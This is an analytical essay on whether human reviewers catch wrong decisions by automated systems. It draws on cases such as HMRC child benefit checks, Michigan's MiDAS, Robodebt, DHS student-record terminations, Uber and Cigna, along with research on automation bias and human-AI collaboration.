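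Less experienced people using a simpler test cleared a larger share of cases, so most of the benefit probably came from the second source of data. The comparison is rough, because the longer search period had probably brought in more people who had long since returned to work in the UK. HMRC also described the simplified check as less robust and more favourable to claimants, so it may have wrongly cleared more people. An experienced official's judgement may do more to lower the wrongful release rate than to raise the catch rate, because someone who recognises a pension or a director's salary can avoid clearing a claimant who lives in Spain.

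To find out, HMRC would have to investigate a random sample of the people each version of the check cleared. Its existing records are not good enough. Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in another written answer, *Child Benefit*, that HMRC could not completely separate the people the payroll check cleared from those who had sent evidence themselves.

A program could carry out much of the simplified check. It could let payments continue if an employer had reported wages in each of the last three months, and refer pensioners and directors to an experienced official. Some of the other filters HMRC added in 2026 need even less judgement. For example, a program can exclude parents whose child was born after the trip by comparing two dates. Such checks also use information the agency already has. Without the payroll check, HMRC asked thousands of people for bank statements and medical papers when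 it could have found evidence of their employment in its own system.

Even so, more of the eligible people in the first rollout were reinstated because they replied to HMRC's enquiries (8,829) than because HMRC cleared them from payroll records (5,327). An earlier payroll check might also have cleared some of the 8,829. But on these figures, a notice period could have protected at least as many people as the payroll check, if they had replied to a letter as promptly as they did to a missing payment.

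### Another British department had already stopped suspending first

In January 2024, two months before HMRC began its pilot, Neil Couling, an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), told MPs that the department had stopped a similar practice. The DWP had been suspending universal credit, a means-tested benefit, for everyone flagged by a fraud-detection system that Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* describes as AI-powered. "We used to suspend all the cases and now we don't suspend," said Couling, who attributed the change to feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

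The DWP also said that a member of staff had always made the final decision on fraud or error. Both statements can be true, because the final decision comes after the suspension. A claimant could lose several months' income before a member of staff made that decision. Jamie Thunder of Z2K, an anti-poverty charity, told Big Issue that claimants could not formally challenge a suspension, because it did not count as a decision to close the claim.

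Couling did not say in the statement how many wrongful suspensions the change prevented, or whether an official now examines each flag before the department acts on it. The DWP may have ended automatic suspension without adding a human check. It is now considering whether to use travel data of its own, and HMRC has told the department about its experience.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. The program could issue a finding of fraud without any official seeing the case, though it passed some cases to an investigator.

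The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the program had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It promised to refund more than $20.8 million.

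These figures do not prove that investigators halved the number of mistakes. The agency did not explain how it chose cases for investigation, and it may have sent investigators the ones with the strongest evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) also indicates that cases with staff involvement included contact with the claimant. Claimants' explanations may have prevented some mistakes that investigators would otherwise have made.

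The 44% figure is also a poor measure of the investigators' work because the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty, leaving out accusations that investigators had already dismissed. For example, an investigator might receive 500 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, dismiss 600 of the wrong ones and confirm the rest. That investigator catches 60% of the wrong flags, and about 44% of the confirmed findings are wrong. Another might receive 500 correct flags and 400 wrong ones and confirm them all. About 44% of those findings are also wrong, but that investigator catches none of the wrong flags. Michigan's figures are consistent with either case.

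A reversed fraud finding also differs from a wrongful loss in the usual sense. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid without intending to commit fraud, so they owed the money back but did not deserve the penalty.

An earlier figure of 93% still circulates widely. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it after the state had examined only some of the 53,633 cases then in question. The Associated Press (2017) put the number examined at 22,427, all decided by the program alone. The 85% comes from the later and larger review of automated cases. The agency did not explain how the two groups relate. If the later group includes all of the earlier one, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the automated findings it examined later. The 93% therefore describes an early group of automated cases and does not apply to all the fraud findings of those years.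 Across both groups in the final review, the agency reversed about 70%.

### Averaged wages in Michigan and Australia

Halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, Michigan published the reasons for its reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a claimant's wages for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who worked in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have earned wages while unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often did not, so some of these claimants may have been guilty, but the agency no longer had valid evidence against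 them.

The investigators had thus let through thousands of findings based on a method that their agency used and that they may not have been allowed to question. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. An investigator could have prevented those mistakes by contacting the claimant earlier. Since August 2015, trained staff have made all fraud decisions in Michigan and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

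Australia used the same kind of arithmetic in Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Previously, staff had investigated discrepancies between tax records and the income benefit recipients reported, asking employers for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, a program did most of this work and recipients had to disprove the result. If they did not supply payslips, the program could divide their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when out of work.

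In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. Staff could have noticed that a debt made no sense and phoned an employer. But the debts would have been just as unlawful if an official had merely approved the averaged figures, as happened with the later job-seeker cancellations.

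### AI and food aid in Michigan

In 2026 Michigan's health department began using AI to read the case files of recipients of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food aid programme. The tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, marks discrepancies for staff to examine before the state pays, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The department says its eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

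This differs from MiDAS, which could issue a fraud finding alone. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, whereas the tool could in ideal conditions scan them all. Software may therefore read a family's file line by line when no second official would have opened it. The department has described safeguards for access to the data, but its statements to States Newsroom include no figures on how often the tool flags a correct case or how often staff disagree with it.

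Michigan also has a financial reason to look for some mistakes more than others. Under a 2025 federal law, states must pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits according to their payment error rate, so an official using the tool can cost Michigan money by approving too large a payment. But States Newsroom, citing the Brookings Institution, notes that this rate does not count people whose applications a state wrongly rejects.

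## How well do reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Even if Michigan published how often its staff disagree with the new SNAP tool, that rate would not show whether staff catch the tool's mistakes. Four hypothetical reviewers who each receive 1,000 flags illustrate why.

| Reviewer | Wrong flags received | Wrong flags stopped | Correct flags dismissed | Override rate | Catch rate | Wrongful release rate |
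|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 288 | 12 | 30% | 72% | 2% |
| Boris | 400 | 60 | 240 | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Carla | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Dev | 400 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 5% | 0% |

Ana and Boris override equally often. Ana prevents most of the wrongful losses, but Boris does worse than someone who dismisses flags at random, because he is more likely to dismiss a correct flag than a wrong one. Carla and Dev rarely override anything. Carla reviews a system that makes few mistakes, and she corrects nearly all of them. Dev lets 380 people lose something they were entitled to.

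Regulators nevertheless treat frequent agreement as a warning sign, as Green notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but the officers could be like Carla or like Dev.

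An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch wrong decisions by fully investigating a random sample of the flags they confirmed. Carla and Dev each confirmed 980 flags. If investigators checked 100 from each reviewer, they would find about 39 wrong ones among Dev's and probably none among Carla's. The agency could measure the wrongful release rate in the same way, using a sample of dismissed flags.

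### Do people improve on the machine?

Green compared 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Some of this evidence concerns automation bias, which can lead people to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. When an official reviews a flag, the relevant error is the second. But Green also cites many experiments in which people rejected good advice, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical could lead them to make that error instead.

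*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an official does at a human checkpoint.

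The average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task on their own. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which online workers did several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When the task was to identify birds in pictures, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. For every 100 pictures, the AI made 27 mistakes and people with the AI made 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes, or 63%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than they corrected.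 Most people can see that a bird has the wrong beak, but a well-written fake review may contain nothing for them to notice.

These results don't directly measure wrongful losses, because accuracy weights both kinds of error equally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and a reviewer stops 60 of them but also dismisses 80 correct ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, so the review would count as a failure in a meta-analysis. Yet 60 people would keep a benefit they were entitled to, and the agency might still catch some of the 80 at a later check.

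The overall pattern has persisted with newer technology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though this comparison rests on the 171 results for which the AI had also been tested alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the update provides little evidence about database matches like the one that flagged Irene.

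### Professionals who knew that the system discriminated

A study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

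One group of 460 participants decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each applicant's gender had raised or lowered the grade.

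Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who decided without a model somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among participants who used the fair model, while those who used the discriminatory model discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet the professionals often went against the model's recommendation. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that they showed algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good) rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with a model as without one.

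The Commission's summary, by EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first point well, but the second depends on whether reviewers are compared with the model alone or with people working without it. People who followed the grades so loosely probably discriminated less than the generic model would have alone, but they disadvantaged women in a way that people who worked without the model did not. Officials who review flags may also have an advantage over these professionals, because they can sometimes ask the person concerned or consult another record.

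### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from administrative records to estimate the risk to the child. If the predicted risk of removal from the home is high enough, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that a technical fault had entered zeros for some of the information the model used, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families.

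*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to study whether staff noticed wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to deviate from it. They had the caller's account and access to the county's records, so, as a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes, they could see the correct information about a family's history when the model had miscalculated it.

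This is some of the best evidence in favour of review, because it comes from experienced staff making real decisions. But it does not show what share of wrong decisions reviewers catch. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the fault did not affect families at random. A score also counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have calculated, and that correct score was itself a prediction. A worker who ignored a miscalculated score could still have made the wrong decision about the child.

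Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured outcomes for children in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of child protection workers could consult a similar risk score for some families but not for others. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of cases in both groups. The teams did not simply investigate the highest-scoring families. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score left them more time to consider what it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances, and they improved most on complicated cases.

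Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They used statistical modelling for this estimate because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. The trial also tested adding a score to work that people already did. Many agencies instead add a person to a process that a program has started, often with less time and information than these teams of about five had.

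### Two scores for the same applicant

A reviewer may also be given a score that would have been different if the developers had made another reasonable choice. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied this at a selective American university in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate, but they placed 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers, without telling them which model it came from.

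When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. Their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but a modest influence remains possible. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so one point would change an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

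The experiment cannot show whether the officers discounted small differences in the score or paid little attention to it at all. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and had set no cut-off, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters. An official who receives a flag is in a different position, because the flag already implies what should happen next.

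A decision can be independent of a score and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. This makes Boris, who was worse than chance, more plausible than he may seem.

### Are checkable facts easier to review?

The hotline tool and the university's models make predictions, whereas many revocations depend on facts. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between diagnostic tasks, which have an answer that people could in principle know, and prognostic tasks, which concern the future. Checking whether Irene earned €2,100 in March is a diagnostic task, and predicting whether she will repay a loan is a prognostic one.

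Whether a decision rests on a prediction or a fact affects what an agency can measure. If a model gives someone a 70% chance of defaulting and she repays the loan, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, since three in ten such people would be expected to repay. The agency needs many cases to tell whether reviewers improve on such predictions. By contrast, an investigator can prove that a single flag about income is wrong. Investigators can also check individual fraud scores, because these estimate whether something is wrong with a claim now rather than what will happen later.

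Research does not clearly show that reviewers do better with facts than with forecasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from diagnostic tasks, such as flying a plane or diagnosing a patient, while researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting. People may therefore make different mistakes about facts, rather than fewer.

When face recognition matches a passer-by to a police photograph, the match is either right or wrong, and an officer can check it by comparing the two faces. But Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a face match that Green calls "clearly incorrect". Experts make similar mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists examined 50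 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

The police and the radiologists looked at the same kind of image as the machine, while the hotline staff also had the caller's account and the family's records. The evidence available to reviewers seems to matter more than whether they are judging a fact or predicting the future, although the comparison is indirect because none of these studies gave the same reviewers both kinds of task. To catch a wrong decision, a reviewer needs evidence the system either did not use or misread. That evidence may still be incomplete. In HMRC's pilot, payroll records exposed only about 27% of the wrong flags.

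An official who sees only Irene's payroll entry is in the same position as the London police. Even someone without special training could notice the late wages if they saw her payslips.

People can also consider circumstances that a system ignores. In Virginia, judges gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their high risk scores suggested, according to Lee and colleagues' account of a study by Stevenson and Doleac. Whether that was an error or good judgement depends on the purpose of the sentence, so comparing it with the score cannot settle the question. A benefits official has the same kind of discretion when the law says the agency "may" cancel a payment.

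### The reviewer's own bias

Discretion can also make a system less fair. After Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode them in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to a study by Albright that Lee and colleagues cite. They also cite a study by Cheng and others of Allegheny County, where discretion had the opposite effect. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and staff reduced it to 9%.

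Grimon and Mills found that bias can come from the staff and that a score can reduce it. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with low risk scores more often than other children with low scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the tool. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so this result is less certain than the fall in injuries.

An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers are biased should compare how often they catch wrong decisions in each group. Comparing how often they override the system is not enough. If the system wrongly flags twice as many immigrants as citizens and reviewers dismiss the same share of flags for both, they may look impartial even though many more immigrants wrongly lose their rights.

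Reviewers also differ from one another. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of risk scores in American bail decisions largely to wide variation in how far judges follow them. Two people with the same flag can get different results depending on who reviews their file. An agency can measure this variation without knowing the right answers, by giving the same files to two officials who decide independently. If they disagree on 20% of files, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Agreement is less informative, because both may have relied on the same faulty record.

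### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Some radiology departments already encourage this. Committing to an answer first is meant to make reviewers examine the evidence themselves instead of looking for reasons to agree with the system. The EDPS says this can help reduce automation bias, but does not say how many errors it prevents.

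Having reviewers record an answer before they see the machine's would at least make their performance easier to measure. Each file would contain the reviewer's first answer, the machine's answer and the reviewer's final answer. Once the agency had established the correct answer for a sample of cases, it could count how often reviewers changed a wrong answer to a correct one after seeing the machine's, and how often they abandoned a correct answer.

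The method is harder to apply to flags, because an official whose queue contains only flagged files knows the program's answer before opening one. To hide that answer, the agency would have to mix in unflagged files, which would expose the papers of people nobody suspected. Judging first also cannot help an official whose only evidence is a payroll entry that belongs to a different Irene Walsh.

### Planted test cases

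Reviewers tend to become less attentive when errors are rare. Airport security counters this with Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this kind of test for human oversight because it keeps people alert and gives them feedback, which they rarely get from real cases. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of feedback.

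The EDPS reports no before-and-after detection rates for the method. Planted cases are still useful for measuring reviewers because the agency knows the right answers. The share of planted wrong flags that an official stops is that official's catch rate. A benefits agency could invent files or adapt closed cases in which the claimant eventually proved they were entitled to benefits. It should also plant correct flags to measure how often officials wrongly dismiss them.

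The result will be reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones in type and difficulty. An agency also cannot plant an error it does not know about. Australia's quality checkers, for example, assumed that the job-seeker system followed the law. If they had designed the test cases, an official who approved an unlawful cancellation would have passed.

### Explanations and training

Policies on human oversight often call for explanations of what the system did. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came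 with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. The EDPS cites a 2023 study that found they could reduce over-reliance on AI when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get it right. A 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. However, the analysis measured improvement over people working alone, and the experiments with and without explanations may have differed in other ways. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept its answer will raise their average performance. It could also lead reviewers to catch fewer wrong flags, because they can stop one only by disagreeing with the AI.

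An explanation is useful to an official to the extent that it can be checked. An official told only "High risk of overpayment" has nothing to look up. If the explanation is "Payroll entry of €2,100 for March, matched by name and date of birth", the official can immediately see two possible mistakes: the entry could be wrong, or it could belong to someone else. But people who notice a defect may still not correct for it, as happened with the professionals who could see the effect of gender on each grade.

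Training has a similarly mixed record. According to Green, automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output. The EDPS cites research in which people relied less on automation after experiencing its failures during training. These findings are compatible, since being told that a program makes mistakes is different from having approved one of its mistakes. An agency could train reviewers on its own past cases in which people wrongly lost rights.

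### A second reviewer or a narrower question

An agency could also have two officials judge each case independently. Suppose each official stops 60% of wrong flags and dismisses 5% of correct ones, and the agency revokes a benefit only if both approve. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop 84% of wrong flags and dismiss almost 10% of correct ones. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because both officials read the same file and will often make the same mistakes. Twice as many people will also see the claimant's papers.

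Rechecking every decision may not be a good use of a reviewer's time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists in four small workshops to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers did not measure how many errors participants caught, so the study is evidence only of how reviewers experience the work.

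Dividing the task between people and AI is a more promising approach. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments had assigned them separate parts in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily have been chance. In the larger body of evidence available by 2026, combinations of people and AI with some division of labour did significantly better than those without. The researchers caution that this is a correlation and recommend controlled experiments to test whether dividing the task causes the improvement.

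In Irene's case, the official could ask the employer whether the March payment included wages from earlier months. Repeating the comparison of €2,100 with €1,500 would achieve nothing, because the program can do that more reliably than any official.

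## Why do some reviews exist only on paper?

In the spring of 2025, US officials ran the names of almost 1.3 million foreign students through a police database, and staff then checked thousands of matches. The staff were good at confirming that each match concerned the right student, but the government has not shown that anyone asked whether a student's police record was a reason to end anything. Reviewers can work hard and still prevent few wrongful losses if they are answering the wrong question. They can also lack the time to read the file, the information to spot a mistake or the power to say no.

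### Checking that it was the right John Smith

The US government keeps a record of each foreign student in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), which universities also use. Andre Watson, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), explained under questioning by Judge Ana Reyes how thousands of these records were terminated. His account is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

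Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, spent two to three weeks running the names in batches through the National Crime Information Center database. This simple comparison of records produced more than 16,000 matches, which staff cut to 13,900. They then checked that the police record and the student record belonged to the same person, and sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department, which issues visas.

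The identity check seems to have worked. DHS later repeated it and told the court it had found 23 false matches. If the roughly 7,500 names that staff dropped in the last step were all false matches, and the second check found all those that staff had missed, staff had caught more than 99% of the false matches.

But even a correct match could be a bad reason to terminate a student's record. The database includes missing people and people who were arrested but never charged. Watson agreed that it would be unfair to terminate a record just because a name appeared there. He said his staff had done a "case-by-case review", sorting the matches by charge and by how each case ended. Reyes replied that she saw no sign of one. In her view "there was no process", only an email listing the students and another that amounted to an order to "get rid of them all". She made these remarks at a hearing, where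 she pressed the two sides to settle and did not rule on the terminations that day.

The plaintiff, Akshar Patel, was about to finish a degree in information systems. Police in Texas had once cited him for reckless driving, and the case was dismissed after he met the terms of an agreement. He said he had disclosed it to the authorities at least twice. The police entry that the government filed in court included the words "case dismissed". DHS terminated his record anyway. The government's lawyer told Reyes that Patel had been in the country lawfully the whole time.

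Emails filed in the case show that DHS ordered the terminations 15 minutes after the State Department replied about the list. Watson had sent the State Department the list of 735 students, including Patel, at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April. The State Department compared it with its own systems and replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day. It proposed to revoke the visas of students who still had valid ones and asked DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of the rest. At 3:50 p.m., a DHS division chief ordered the termination of the records of everyone on the list, including students with valid visas, though the State Department had not asked for that in its email. Even if the chief spent all 15 minutes reading the list, that is about 1.2 seconds per student.

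DHS staff had established who the students were, and the State Department had established which of them had valid visas. Neither finding settles whether a dismissed driving charge justifies ending a student's record. Each department may have assumed that the other had considered this. Watson testified that the State Department did its own analysis, but he did not know what it involved. The State Department returned all the names. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks the policy because many foreign students are scientists, concluded in *Visa and immigration policy* that it remains unclear whether case-by-case review spared anyone.

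A team of 10 to 20 people could have properly reviewed all 6,400 matches in one and a half to three weeks, about as long as the sweep itself took. This assumes ten minutes per match, or about 1,070 hours in total. Many cases would have needed far less time, because staff had already sorted the matches by charge and outcome. Excluding dismissed charges would have protected Patel without anyone opening another document.

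The government mainly argued that a termination is only a "red flag" for the university to follow up and does not by itself end a student's right to be in the country. That would make a quick check easier to excuse. However, the reason entered for Patel began with "failure to maintain status", and the government's lawyer acknowledged that some universities had barred students from classes after seeing a termination. He also conceded that this was the wrong reason for Patel. He could not say who had selected it, and suggested that it might have been a contractor or a junior employee. Reyes pointed out that DHS could have alerted universities by letter without changing the records.

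DHS reactivated the records on 25 April 2025. The next day, according to AIP, DHS issued a policy that lets staff terminate a record because of a revoked visa only after confirming that the State Department has revoked it. This would have helped Patel, who had no visa to revoke. But it is another check on a fact, so a student whose visa the State Department revokes over a dismissed charge can still lose the record even when DHS staff do the check correctly. In May 2025 a federal judge in California blocked DHS nationwide from reversing the reactivations. The mass terminations had not resumed by March 2026, but the State Department had kept revoking student visas, about 8,000 of them in 2025.

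### "No excuse" meant "cancel"

The officials who reviewed Australian job seekers' cases had more contact with them than the DHS staff had with the people in their cases. They spoke to job seekers and asked why they had missed an appointment or another requirement. From April 2022 the law also required officials to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, but the software still treated "no excuse" as "cancel". An official could not record that a job seeker had no excuse but would lose her home.

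The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. Some outlets have reported 9,642 people because they misread the footnote mark "2" after 964 in the Ombudsman's first report as part of the number. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of those using the employment service, and 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. An official exercising discretion would have had to consider these circumstances.

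The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that two teams at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had overlooked the new question. The policy team assumed that the lawyers also understood the automation, while the lawyers, who drafted the change, assumed that the policy team understood what the change meant. Services Australia, whose officials handled the cases, noticed that the word "must" had been removed from the draft law. In April 2021 it asked DEWR about the removal and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR answered that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising the matter again.

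By DEWR's own assessment, a real review would have prevented about two-thirds of these cancellations. Its compensation scheme covers only people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the discretion lawfully, and by 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or 68%. The true share could be higher, because the department required evidence of a loss and some people may have had little left after three years. It could also be lower, because staff who know that their department broke the law may be more generous than an official deciding at the time.

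A wider question would not have been enough if officials lacked the information to answer it. Private employment services, known as providers, deal with most job seekers and are supposed to record any problems that stop them from meeting the requirements. Investigators from the Commonwealth Ombudsman observed Services Australia's interviews and found that the information from providers was often minimal and generic. Job seekers' ability to speak up for themselves, and their willingness to tell a stranger about their lives, made the most difference. In the third quarter of 2024, 61% of findings that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements rested on information the person had only just disclosed. An official who relied on the file alone would probably have got many of those cases wrong.

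DEWR had draft legal advice on the problem by March 2024, but cancellations continued until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered that the department had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers instead of taking it on itself. Front-line officials could not have ended the cancellations on their own, even if they had read the new law and seen the mistake.

In DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the department promised to add "human decision-makers", who would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before any payment is reduced or cancelled for missed requirements. The government set aside A$44 million, most of it for these decision-makers, according to The Point (2026), a news site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank. The old process also had human decision-makers, but the new ones would have to answer a different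 question. The promise is worth little unless the software lets them stop a reduction or cancellation.

DEWR has begun to bring penalties back in stages. On 26 October 2026, it resumed cancelling payments for people who do not get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. These cancellations are a different kind from the 964. It also resumed suspending payments for people who refuse or fail to start a suitable job. *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (The Point, 2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government to abandon its plans to restart cancellations, arguing that the safeguards were inadequate and the legal problems unresolved.

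On the same day, the Ombudsman published a report on another Australian system in which staff lack authority. Assessors use a digital tool to evaluate older people for aged care and cannot change its result, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to introduce a review for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. These assessors meet the person and know enough to spot a bad result, so more training or a longer appointment would not help.

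### Uber could not show what its reviewers did

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software had detected suspicious patterns, but the company said that employees on a specialist risk team in Kraków had then investigated and made the decisions, so the decisions were not solely automated. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, partly because Uber said that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

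The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deciding. Uber said it was disappointed and maintained that people had made the decisions.

The employees in Kraków may have been careful, and the court did not find that they never looked at the files. But under the GDPR an organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance, so a company that keeps no useful record of a review can be in the same legal position as one that never did the review. The two-person rule did not solve this, because two people can approve a closure as mechanically as one.

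Uber would have done better to describe the evidence in each case than to describe its procedure. Suppose the software flags a driver for sharing his account because he logged in from two places within an hour. A record might show that an employee compared the login locations with the driver's completed trips, asked him about them and rejected his explanation for a stated reason. A judge could then tell whether the employee had examined the accusation or had only confirmed that the software made it. The driver could also respond to the evidence, for example by pointing out that he had two phones.

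### Refusals signed in batches

US health insurers employ doctors to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the code for the test or procedure with the code for the diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the program sent the claim to a doctor to refuse. Doctors could sign off these refusals in batches, and a former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit".

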